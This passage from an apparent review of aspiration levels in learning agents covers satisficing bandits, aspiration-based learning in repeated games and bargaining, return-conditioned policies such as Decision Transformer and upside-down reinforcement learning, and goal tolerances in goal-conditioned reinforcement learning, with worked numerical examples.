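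Satisficing regret is constant if some policy exceeds the level. A more general version of the algorithm also limits ordinary regret if no policy does, as the established algorithm UCRL2 would. Both results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. A robot that might fall down the stairs and break violates this assumption, and trying every action everywhere would be reckless for it.

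### When the right level depends on the situation

Many programs face contextual bandit problems, in which they receive information before each choice, such as who is about to see an advertisement. One visitor might click on the two best advertisements with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and another with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If the level is 0.7, no advertisement is good enough for the second visitor, and if it is 0.3, the two best are both good enough for the first.

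In *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021) keep the level constant, though they acknowledge that the best level changes with the context. For their artificial tests, they selected only cases in which a fixed level separated the best option from the second best. Their program had lower regret than two standard algorithms when that level was 0.5 or 0.9, but not when it was 0.7. The program took longer to start exploiting what it had learned when the level was high. Ito and colleagues replaced the linear estimates with a neural network and set the level at 0.65, slightly below the ideal 0.7 for their artificial data. Their program had the lowest regret of the algorithms they tested, both on those data and on sensor readings from a space shuttle.

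Minami and colleagues also tested their program on a set of mushroom descriptions, with a level of 4. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points, and leaving any mushroom earns 0. Eating a poisonous one either earns 5 or loses 35, for an average of −15. Eating an edible mushroom therefore meets the level, but with a poisonous one, eating falls 19 points short on average and leaving falls 4 short. An agent that followed the original rule exactly, and could recognise every poisonous mushroom, would still eat about 17% of them, because it would keep exploring for something better than 0. The program only approximates the shares of past trials, so its actual rate may have differed. Its regret was lower than that of one standard algorithm. A separate level of −1 for poisonous mushrooms would solve the problem, because leaving them would then meet the level.

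## How levels move when agents learn from and against each other

In a bandit problem, the agent's aspiration level doesn't affect the rewards its options offer, but it does when those rewards depend on another learner. The agent's level influences how it acts, its actions affect the other learner's results, and those results move the other learner's level. A level that was once feasible may later be out of reach because the other learner's level has risen.

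Game theorists study such situations as repeated games. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and every week each decides whether to clean the kitchen. If both clean, each gets a payoff of 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each is better off not cleaning, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both clean than if neither does. Cleaning counts as cooperating and not cleaning as defecting.

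### Two satisficers in a prisoner's dilemma

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) showed that two players who merely satisfice can learn to cooperate. Each player follows four rules:

1. If the last payoff met the level, repeat the last action.
2. If it fell short, switch with a probability that depends on the shortfall.
3. Move the level a fraction w of the way towards the last payoff.
4. On rare occasions, a random shock moves the level up or down.

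The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that another player exists.

Suppose w is 0.01 and a dissatisfied player switches with a probability equal to the shortfall, up to 30%. Ana and Ben have both been defecting for a long time, so their levels are at 1. Then a shock raises Ana's level to 1.10. The table shows one way the next four weeks could go.

| Week | Ana | Ben | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Ana's new level | Ben's new level |
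|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1.099 | 1.000 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 | 1.088 | 1.020 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1.087 | 1.020 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.096 | 1.030 |

Ana's first attempt to cooperate fails, and she gives it up. But Ben got 3 that week, which raised his level, so he is no longer content with 1. Once both are dissatisfied, they may switch in the same week. Each then gets more than their level, and both keep cooperating.

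The chance of a joint switch as early as week 4 is only about 0.2%. Usually only one of them switches, and the other gets 3 again. Their combined payoff that week is 3, which is more than the sum of their levels, so the levels tend to rise. Higher levels create larger shortfalls, which make a joint switch more likely.

Mutual cooperation is much harder to dislodge. Suppose both levels are at 2 and a shock leads Ana to defect. Ben gets 0 and soon defects too. Both now get 1 while their levels are still close to 2, so each has a 30% chance of switching every week. If we ignore the small fall in their levels, they would take about 27 weeks on average to switch together and start cooperating again. Mutual defection would satisfy them only if both levels fell to 1, and after 69 weeks of it the levels would have fallen only halfway.

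This depends on the levels moving slowly. If w were 0.5, two weeks of mutual defection would bring the levels from 2 down to 1.25. The chance that neither player switched again before the next shock would be 8%, compared with practically zero when w is 0.01. Fast levels also make it harder to escape mutual defection. After the shock that raised her level to 1.10, Ana is almost certain to try cooperating at some point if w is 0.01. If w is 0.5, the chance is only about 19%, because her level soon drops back to 1.

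### What the theorem requires

Karandikar and colleagues prove that, in the long run, both players cooperate most of the time, whatever levels they started with, if shocks are rare enough and levels move slowly enough. The proof first lets the probability of a shock shrink towards zero and then lets w do so, as Napel (2002) explains in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*. The proof also assumes that a satisfied player always repeats the last action, and that even a very dissatisfied player sometimes does.

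Without shocks, any outcome can become permanent. Ana and Ben could defect forever with levels of 1. Ana could also clean every week for a payoff of 0, with a level that has fallen to 0, while Ben gets 3 and has a level of 3. Shocks release the players from such states, but the theorem does not establish how soon. If each player's level receives a shock once every 10,000 weeks on average, the average wait for the first is about 5,000 weeks.

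*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) corrected the model and extended it to any number of players and actions. Its results cover coordination games, in which the players' interests largely coincide. If aspiration levels move slowly enough, the players almost always choose the outcome that is best for everyone. In symmetric games where players share a limited resource, such as a radio channel, each player also gets the good outcomes as often as the others do.

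Other models are less encouraging. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player switches actions whenever dissatisfied. If both players have a fixed level of 1.5, mutual defection lasts one week before they switch to cooperation and stay there. If the level is 1, mutual defection satisfies them and they never stop. If it is 2.5, neither outcome satisfies them, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for an average payoff of 1.5. For cooperation to last, a rule that adjusts the levels has to raise them above 1 without taking them past 2.

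Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, concluded that in many games with two players and two actions, adaptation rules based only on a player's own payoffs are not enough to make win-stay, lose-shift players efficient. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, found that learning can settle on efficient outcomes, but also on some inefficient ones where neither player could do better by switching actions alone. The players' initial levels can affect which outcome they reach. Karandikar and colleagues' result is therefore a special case that relies on slowly adapting levels, random switching and occasional shocks.

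### Levels in learning automata

Engineers use similar ideas to get separate devices to coordinate without a central controller. One method is the learning automaton, a program that keeps a probability for each action and, each time it takes an action, raises that action's probability by an amount proportional to the payoff. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) shows the weakness of this method with a game called the stag hunt. Two players each choose A or B. They get 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 3. Ordinary automata can end up choosing B, because a player who chooses A gets only 1 when the other chooses B.

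Chasparis added an aspiration level that follows the program's average payoff. If a payoff meets the level, the program raises the action's probability as before, and if the payoff is below the level, the increase is smaller. Suppose the program chooses B half the time and receives 4 for it. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of B rises to 0.52 if the level is 4. If the level is 5 and the program cuts the increase to a tenth, the probability rises only to 0.502. A program whose level has reached 5 therefore shifts slowly toward an action that yields 4.

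As random experiments become rarer, players using this rule spend almost all their time in the best equilibrium of a coordination game. The proof requires all payoffs to be positive and does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains at the other's expense.

In the 2018 design, the level moves faster than the choice probabilities. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, reverses this, so the program remembers good results for longer and has more time to look for better actions. The new analysis also allows for limited noise in the payoffs and covers a much wider range of games. Slow levels help when the players need time to find a better outcome, but they are evidently not essential in every design.

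### Wearing down the other side

Slow adaptation can also help one player at the other's expense. Napel applied Karandikar and colleagues' rules to a small bargaining game. A proposer can offer an equal split, which gives each player 2, or keep 3 and offer 1. The equal split always goes through, but the responder can reject the low offer, which leaves both with nothing. When shocks are rare and levels adapt slowly, the players almost always reach an agreement, but which one depends on how large the shocks can be.

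Napel's standard simulation used less extreme settings, with w = 0.2 and a 5% chance per round of a shock to each player's level. The players split equally in 62% of rounds and unequally in 37%, and the responder rejected the offer in only 1.5%. When Napel varied how fast one player's level adapted, that player earned more on average with slower adaptation.

For example, suppose the proposer's level is 2.4 and the responder's is 1.5, so neither the equal nor the unequal split satisfies both, and the responder rejects a low offer. If w is 0.2 for both players, their levels fall to 1.92 and 1.2, and the equal split now satisfies both. If the proposer's w is 0.05 instead, two rejections bring the levels to 2.17 and 0.96. The responder would now accept 1, but the proposer still wants more than 2, so only the unequal split satisfies both.

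Players also did better if they were slow to switch actions after a severe disappointment, though rejections became more common when both players were slow to switch. Surprisingly, frequent, large shocks to a player's own aspiration level helped that player. An upward shock makes the player challenge an unfavourable agreement, while the other player usually doesn't notice a downward shock that occurs under a favourable one.

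These results point to a weakness in agents that act for a principal, because whoever controls an agent's payoffs can lower its level by giving it bad ones. Suppose an agent with a level of 1 tries cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma against someone who always defects, and gets 0. With w = 0.5 and the switching rule from the flat, there is a 28% chance that its level falls so fast that it keeps cooperating and getting 0 until a shock disturbs it. With w = 0.01, the chance is negligible.

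The opponent in this example needs no plan, but an opponent who understood the rule could exploit it deliberately. Napel suggests testing whether people who play against satisficing machines learn to do this. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, argue that a learner in such settings needs both efficiency with cooperative partners and security against exploitation by hostile ones. The theorem about slow levels provides only efficiency, because it assumes that both players follow the same rules.

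A principal could make its agent's level adapt more slowly, but the other side can do the same. If both levels in the bargaining dispute moved with w = 0.01, the players might go through 19 rejections instead of one before either agreement satisfied both. A floor protects an agent more firmly, but the two sides' floors have to leave room for a deal. A responder with a floor of 1.5 can never become content with 1, however long the proposer holds out. If the proposer also had a floor of 2.5, no agreement would satisfy both.

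### Levels copied from other agents

So far, each player's level has followed its own payoffs. A level can also follow what others earn, as when shareholders compare a firm's profits with those of the rest of the economy. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy with many separate markets, each shared by two firms. In the simplest version, every firm's level equals the average profit across all markets. A firm tries something new if it earns less than this average and otherwise carries on as before.

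Two firms in a market cooperate by restricting competition. With the payoffs from the flat, they then earn 2 each, which the average can never exceed, so they never change. As long as at least one market is cooperative, the average is above 1, so two competing firms, which earn 1 each, are both dissatisfied. A firm that cooperates alone earns 0 and is also dissatisfied. Markets can therefore enter the cooperative state but not leave it.

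Suppose only 1% of markets start out cooperative, both firms defect in the rest, and dissatisfied firms choose between the two actions at random. The share of cooperative markets rises to 26% after one period, 73% after ten and 92% after twenty. Dixon proves that it approaches 100% under three conditions, provided at least some markets are cooperative at some point:

1. The two firms can reach the highest possible joint profit while earning equal amounts.
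2. In the long run, the level is at least the average profit, but never more than each firm would earn by sharing that highest joint profit equally.
3. A dissatisfied firm has at least some minimum chance of choosing any available action.

The first condition fails if a lone defector earns 6 instead of 3, because a cooperator and a defector then average 3, more than two cooperators do. The economy never settles, and in the long run only one market in eight is cooperative at any time. Cooperation is also disrupted if one firm in each market always earns slightly less than its rival, because that firm stays below average even when everyone cooperates and so keeps experimenting. Dixon shows that a slightly lower aspiration level for the weaker firms can prevent this, but if it is too low, they may also become content with mutual defection.

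Oechssler (2001), in *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels*, also found that levels equal to the population average lead to cooperation. But Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that when players in a large population meet a new opponent each round, some keep cooperating, but always fewer than half.

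Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, shows that even when opponents change, whether players cooperate can depend on whose payoff they compare with their own. In one version, each player looks at the new opponent's last payoff before they play, and switches actions if it was higher than their own. A player who earned 1 from mutual defection and meets one who earned 2 from mutual cooperation switches to cooperation, so both then cooperate. Eventually everyone cooperates. Some cooperation survives even if part of the population always defects, as long as that part is less than half.

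In the other version, players compare themselves with a randomly chosen third person and then play against someone else. Cooperators who see a defector's high payoff switch to defection. Defectors who see a higher payoff may switch to cooperation, but their next opponent may well exploit them. If half the players cooperate at first, 37.5% cooperate in the next round, 31% in the round after that, and none in the long run.

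| Model | Opponent | Source of the level | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karandikar and colleagues | always the same | own past payoffs | cooperation most of the time |
| Dixon, Oechssler | always the same | population average | full cooperation |
| Vega Redondo and Palomino | new each round | population average | less than half cooperate |
| Posch | new each round | new opponent's last payoff | full cooperation |
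| Posch | new each round | a random third person's last payoff | full defection |

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation in these models means the players do well, which can be bad for people outside the game. Dixon and Oechssler both describe this result among competing firms as collusion. In one of Dixon's examples, two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, each produces one-third, the price is one-third and each earns about 0.111. If they maximise joint profit, each produces one-quarter, the price rises to one-half and each earns 0.125.

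Dixon simulated an economy of such markets in which firms could choose among 21 output levels, and average profits rose to 0.125. This reduces the buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, by 44%. The buyers' loss is three and a half times the firms' combined gain.

The firms can reach this outcome without an agreement, and without even knowing that they have a rival. Each firm tries something new when its profit falls below its aspiration level and otherwise keeps doing what it was doing. A regulator who looked for secret messages between them would find none. Each firm's owners would see the rising levels as healthy ambition, because neither the profits nor the levels include the cost to buyers.

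The outcome here also depends on which peers firms compare themselves with. In this model, firms compare themselves with the whole economy and end up colluding at buyers' expense. Dixon contrasts it with an earlier model by the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which firms imitate the most successful competitor in their own market. The firm that produces more earns more than its rivals, so the others copy it, and output rises until the market is fully competitive.

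## Policies that are told what return to achieve

The agents described so far compare each result with an aspiration level and search or switch when the result falls short. A policy can instead receive an aspiration level as an input, along with its observations, and choose actions to meet it. This input is a target return, the total reward the policy should collect by the end of the episode. Anyone who wants a different result can change the target and keep the same policy.

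### Learning from the returns that followed

Developers can train such a policy using only recorded behaviour. For each step of an episode, they add up the rewards from that step to the end and attach the sum as a label. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label. The recorded behaviour can be good or bad, because a bad episode is still a correct example of how to get a low return.

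*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the same year, into a working algorithm. The method is called upside-down because it predicts an action from a return, whereas many reinforcement-learning methods predict the return from an action. The policy also receives the number of steps it has left. If N records start in the same situation and collect the requested return in that number of steps, and N<sub>a</sub> of them begin with action a, the policy chooses a with probability N<sub>a</sub>/N. A neural network approximates these probabilities when there are too many situations to count.

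In a small example from the same paper, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only possible action loses 1. Another action earns 1 point and ends the episode. If the target is 1 point in one step, the policy takes the 1-point action. If the target is 1 point in two steps, the policy takes the 2-point action and subtracts those points from the target. This leaves a target of −1 for the last step, which the losing action meets.

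*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of training to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The policy reads the latest situations, actions and remaining targets as one sequence and predicts the next action. On nine sets of records from simulated walking and running robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 46.4 for a policy that copied the records without labels. On most of these tasks, copying only the best part of the records did about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that a high target works largely by picking out the best recorded behaviour.

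Subtracting rewards from the target leaves the total unchanged, so it is not adaptation. Poor results lower the level under the averaging rule, but here they raise the average reward the policy needs per remaining step. If the target is 100 over ten steps and the policy has only 30 after five, it needs 14 per step instead of 10. If it has 95 after five steps, it needs only 5 more, so it copies records in which an agent earned 5 in five steps. It therefore slows down in a good episode, like the New York cab drivers who went home early on rainy days. Some AI designs that aim for a set level carry the target forward differently, preserving its expected value.

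### Who chooses the target

Often a person picks the target return, such as the return an expert would get. To do this, they have to find out what returns are possible in each new task.

Upside-down reinforcement learning generates its own targets during training:

1. Keep a fixed number of the best episodes so far and discard the rest.
2. Take the episodes with the highest returns from this collection, and calculate the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns.
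3. Draw new targets at random between M and M + S, and set the number of steps to the average length of those episodes.
4. Run the policy with these targets, add the new episodes to the collection, train again and repeat.

Under this rule, M can rise but never fall, because a new episode only replaces one with a lower return. A lucky result therefore raises M permanently, as it would any level that can only rise. Suppose an agent has stopped improving, and its returns vary randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If the rule uses the best 25 episodes, M still rises from about 147 after 1,000 episodes to about 162 after 10,000. Srivastava and colleagues test the finished policy with M as the target, and acknowledge that this assumes the agent can repeat its best returns with high probability.

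LinkedIn uses a target-conditioned policy to decide whether to send a user a notification. According to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a hand-picked total did not suit this task because some rewards, such as clicks, arrive only after the next decision, so the policy can't subtract them from the target in time. A total outside the plausible range can also lead to results far from what was requested. The policy therefore learns the quantiles of the return for each user and moment. For the 90% quantile, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate, which pushes the prediction up to a value that 90% of returns stay below. The operator chooses a quantile, and the policy converts it into a target. User sessions rose by 0.72% compared with the previous system, but the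 comparison was between two complete systems, so it does not show how much the quantiles contributed.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single policy for 41 Atari video games, also sets its own target returns. It predicts how likely each return is, multiplies this by the probability that such a return comes from expert play, and draws a target from the resulting distribution. Its designers assumed that the probability of expert play rises exponentially with the return, on the same scale from −20 to 100 for every game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) shows that this rule could select targets between 60 and 100 in games whose data contain no such returns.

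Tatematsu and Wachi's Multi-Game Target Return Optimizer changes both factors without retraining the policy. Its data-driven expert return distribution replaces the exponential curve with counts from each game's recorded episodes. It treats the last tenth of the recorded agent's training as expert play. If 200 recorded episodes of a game ended with 30 points, and 120 of those came from the last tenth, the probability for 30 points is proportional to 120/200, or 0.6.

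The other component, Bayes-adjusted return prediction, corrects the policy's forecast of its returns. Over the first 20 steps, it measures how far the forecast differs from the frequencies in the records, using a quantity D that is zero when the two agree. It then combines the logarithms of the two distributions, giving the forecast a weight of 1/(1 + D) and the records the rest, so the forecast's weight is a half when D is 1 and a quarter when D is 3.

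Tatematsu and Wachi tested 39 games on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The average over the middle half of the results rose 28%, from 1.35 to 1.73. The score rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in 4. The expert count alone raised the average to 1.61 and the corrected forecast alone to 1.37, so most of the gain came from fitting the targets to each game's records. With such targets, however, the score in the game Frostbite fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

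### Targets outside the data

If no record contains the requested return, N is zero and the counting rule is undefined. A neural network still outputs an action, but the training data did not determine which one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, says that a target far above the data asks the policy to extrapolate in a way that training does not constrain. Chen and colleagues got returns above the best in the data by asking for more in the game Seaquest, but a user can't tell beforehand whether this will work. Asking for less also has a drawback. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a low target makes the policy imitate mediocre episodes.

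A target that starts out reasonable can also move outside the range of the training data during an episode. If the policy needs 70 points in its last five steps, the data may contain no example of earning that much so quickly. Penalties make this worse, because subtracting a negative reward raises the target. After a penalty of 50, a policy with 200 still to collect has to collect 250. Srivastava and colleagues saw this in a simulated moon landing, and capped the remaining target at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows.

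### When a high return was luck

Even a target that appears in the data can lead to poor results if that return came from chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 or a gamble that pays 10 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. The data contain 1,000 episodes, half with each choice. Of the 500 gambles, 50 paid 10 and 450 paid 0.

| Target | Matching records | Choice in those records | Average return of the policy |
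|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | always the gamble | 1 |
| 6 | 500 | always the sure option | 6 |
| 0 | 450 | always the gamble | 1 |

The policy returns 1 on average when asked for 10, and 6 when asked for 6. More data would not help, because every episode that returned 10 would still be a gamble. As Rawat puts it, a high target in a random environment selects for a high upper tail, not a high mean. Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on what the principal wants. If she needs exactly 10 and has no use for 6, the gamble is her only chance. If she asked for 10 because she wanted as much as possible, the gamble is a mistake, since asking for 6 would bring in more on average.

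A quantile helps only if the operator happens to choose a suitable one. In these data, the 90% quantile of the return is 6, which leads to the sure option, and the 97% quantile is 10, which leads to the gamble.

The way upside-down reinforcement learning sets its targets makes the problem worse. If the agent keeps the best 50 of the 1,000 episodes, it keeps only the 50 winning gambles. M is then 10 and S is 0, so the agent always targets a return of 10 and always gambles. It has discarded every record of the sure 6, so further training can't lead it back to that choice.

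*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the policy fails even to match its target. One action always gives a return of 1. A second gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The data contain both equally often, along with a third action that never gives exactly 1, so two-thirds of the records with a return of 1 come from the first action and one-third from the second. With a target of 1, the policy chooses the two actions in those proportions and averages −0.17, although the first action would meet the target every time.

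Repeating the training doesn't necessarily remove this error. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the request names a state to reach instead of a return. Two states are requested equally often, and the policy chooses between two actions. The first action leads to the first state 60% of the time and to the second state 40% of the time, and the second action does the reverse. Among the records that reached a given state, 60% used the action more likely to reach it, so the policy learns to choose that action 60% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while always choosing the better action would succeed in 60%. The next round of training gives the same result, because both actions are still equally common in the data overall. Even a policy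 that starts out perfect drops to 52% after one round.

If each action always led to its own state, the policy would learn the right choice in a single round. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that repeated training converges to an optimal policy in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. An optimal policy here is one that is most likely to fulfil each request, so a policy that gambles when asked for 10 would be optimal.

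Adding a little randomness to a deterministic environment changes the policy's success only slightly after any fixed number of training rounds. For unlimited training, Štrupl and colleagues prove similar results under extra conditions, or for a variant that mixes in some random actions. But in an environment that is already random, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the success rate abruptly. The proofs cover finite environments with unlimited data and no errors from a neural network. They help explain why these methods do well on nearly deterministic benchmarks, but they give no guarantee in a case like the 10% gamble.

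Paster and colleagues propose changing the labels. They prove that a policy can meet a target reliably only if knowing that an episode met it gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups that satisfy this condition as closely as possible. One network assigns the groups, and a second uses them to predict what the environment will do next. Training adjusts the first network to make those predictions worse. ESPER then labels every episode with the average return of its group.

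In the example with the sure 6, the groups would be the two choices, with labels of 6 and 1. A target of 6 leads to the sure option, and no record has a label of 10. The table shows each method's best result, where 1 is the highest possible average. CQL is an established method that estimates the value of actions and takes no target.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
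| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

### Do policies track their targets?

Early tests suggested that these policies achieve roughly the return they are given as a target. Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained agent different targets in the moon-landing task and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the target and the average return, although some agents did not produce very low returns when asked to. Chen and colleagues also reported high correlations. But a policy that always achieved half its target return would also have a perfect correlation. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) therefore uses a stricter measure, the absolute difference between the target and the achieved return, and concludes that the Decision Transformer does not align the two.

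Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several such policies on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, most policies behaved much the same whatever the target. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second network that estimates the long-term value of actions. During training, the method shifts the target up or down at random and penalises the policy if a higher target leads to an action of lower estimated value. The table shows the typical gap between target and result, averaged over nine sets of records, and the average score when the aim was to score as high as possible. QT is an earlier method that pushes the policy towards actions of high estimated value whatever the target.

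| Method | Gap between target and result | Score when aiming high |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT scored much higher than the Decision Transformer but tracked its targets much worse, so a high score is no evidence that a user can control the policy. Q-ALIGN DT did well on both, but its accuracy depended on the data. On HalfCheetah, the gap between target and achieved return was 1.2 with one dataset and 17.8 with another. Yang and Zhang also prove, under idealised assumptions, that their policy becomes a value maximiser as the target grows without limit, so setting a huge target has the same effect as setting none.

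Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, check each action before the policy takes it. Their system, Doctor, draws several numbers close to the target, generates a candidate action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target. If the best candidate's true value is within 2 points of the target and no estimate is off by more than 3, the chosen action's true value is within 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 points of the target. With this check, the average gap from the target fell from 26.2 to 16.2 on one robot, from 12.9 to 10.4 on a second and from 28.6 to 12.0 on a third.

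Low targets may still have little effect. In one maze demonstration, Doctor was given targets of 10, 40 and 80 and achieved returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

The simulated robots in these tests are close to deterministic, so good tracking there is little evidence that a system handles the luck problem. Doctor's check could help in principle. With a target of 10, it would favor the sure 6 over the gamble, whose average value of 1 is further from the target. But the system can only choose among the candidates it generates, and numbers close to 10 may produce only the gamble. Its value estimates can also be too optimistic, because Pei and colleagues allow results above the estimate to count more than results below it. If they count nine times as much, the estimate for the gamble is 5. If they count nineteen times as much, it is 6.8, and the gamble looks better than the sure 6.

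A policy may also respond to its target without getting more reward. In *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, Wang (2026) trained a Decision Transformer to predict the genre of the next film a user would watch, with the user's next 20 ratings as the return. The policy's input was the last 20 steps, each with its own return label. Setting all 20 labels to a high target instead of a low one raised the share of crime films among the predictions by 23.6 percentage points. Changing only the current label raised it by 1.8 points. In a policy trained on shuffled labels, changing all 20 raised the share by only 2.1 points.

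The large response therefore depended on a history in which every step had the same future return, which no real user has. When Wang raised the current target, the average rating rose only from 3.558 to 3.562 stars in cases where the policy's prediction matched the film the user watched. On a second dataset, about anime, the target had almost no effect on the predicted genres.

Wang had no live users and could score only films that users had already chosen, so the audit does not show that such a recommender would fail in use. The audit also differs from normal use of a Decision Transformer, where the target starts high and falls with each reward. Wang recommends four checks before anyone describes a target as a control: changing only the current label, comparing with a policy that has no labels, comparing with one trained on shuffled labels, and testing whether the reward itself rises.

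### How a target return differs from an aspiration level

An aspiration level is a minimum, whereas a target return is a number to match. If the available actions are worth 3 and 9, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 5 takes the action worth 9, while Doctor with a target return of 5 takes the action worth 3, because 3 is closer to 5.

The meaning of "feasible" therefore changes too. An aspiration level of 5 is feasible here because one option exceeds it. Pei and colleagues call a target feasible only if some action's value equals it or comes arbitrarily close, so by their definition a target of 5 is not feasible.

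A satisficer also uses its aspiration level to decide when to stop searching. A target-conditioned policy doesn't search when it is in use. After missing its target, it will behave the same way in the next episode if the target is unchanged. A target return becomes more like an aspiration level when a rule outside the policy updates it in response to results, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. Even then, reaching the target doesn't end the search, because the next target is at least as high as the average return of the best episodes so far.

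This separation helps a principal, because a target that she sets herself cannot drift. If a rule sets it, however, the target can erode as the salesperson's did. Suppose an operator always requests the median return in the training data, the policy always falls 5% short, and developers retrain it only on its latest results. Each retraining then lowers the target by 5%, even though the operator still requests the median.

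## Policies that are given goals, and agents that choose their own

A target return specifies how much reward a policy should collect. A goal-conditioned policy instead receives a description of the outcome, such as a place to reach or a position for an object. The goal is an input alongside the policy's observations, so the same policy can pursue many goals.

### How close is close enough

Someone has to define what counts as reaching a goal. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to any point in a square 10 metres wide. An attempt succeeds if

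d(f(s), g) ≤ ε

Here s is the robot's state, f(s) is the part of it that matters (its position), g is the goal, d is the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance, which was half a metre. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Some tolerance is necessary because the probability of hitting an exact point in continuous space is zero (*Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

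The goal is something to match, such as a target return, and the tolerance is the aspiration level because it sets how close a match is good enough. With a tolerance of 50 cm, a robot that gets within 49 cm of the target point earns as much as one that reaches it exactly, and one that gets no closer than 51 cm earns nothing.

Doubling the tolerance can change what a policy learns. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a mark. With a gentle push, the puck stops 5 cm from the mark nine times out of ten and otherwise gets stuck far short. With a hard hit, it stops anywhere from 0 to 20 cm from the mark, with every distance equally likely.

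| Tolerance | Success with gentle push | Success with hard hit | What the policy learns | Median miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 90% | 50% | gentle push | 5 cm |
| 20 cm | 90% | 100% | hard hit | 10 cm |

A wide tolerance also makes it easier to start learning. A circle of radius half a metre covers 0.8% of the walking robot's square, and a circle of radius one metre covers 3.1%, so an untrained robot would succeed by luck about four times as often with the larger circle. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore treats the tolerance as part of the task and tightens it during training. For goals inside walls, which the agent cannot reach, the method keeps looser tolerances even late in training. This resembles Simon's idea that the aspiration level falls when no option meets it.

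Published success rates depend on the tolerance too. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) accepted a sliding puck within 20 cm of its target, while *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) allowed 3 cm in a similar task and also plotted the success rate over a range of tolerances. A test based on a tolerance also checks only what the goal specifies. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) warns that some states that pass the test may be bad starting points for the next goal. For example, a car could reach the right spot on the road too fast to take the next bend.

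### Learning from a miss

A policy that gets a reward only for success learns little while it keeps failing. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it contains a lesson about reaching that spot. Their method, hindsight relabelling, works as follows:

1. Give the policy a goal and let it make an attempt.
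2. Store every step with that goal and its reward, which is −1 until the policy reaches the goal and 0 once it has.
3. Pick one or more goals that the attempt did reach, such as the puck's final position.
4. Store the same steps again with each of these goals, and recalculate the rewards.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of the original and relabelled records.

The relabelled records are accurate because the goal influences what the policy does but not how the puck slides. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from behaviour aimed at a different goal. It also assumes a pass-or-fail reward and a known way to tell which goal a state achieves, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains.

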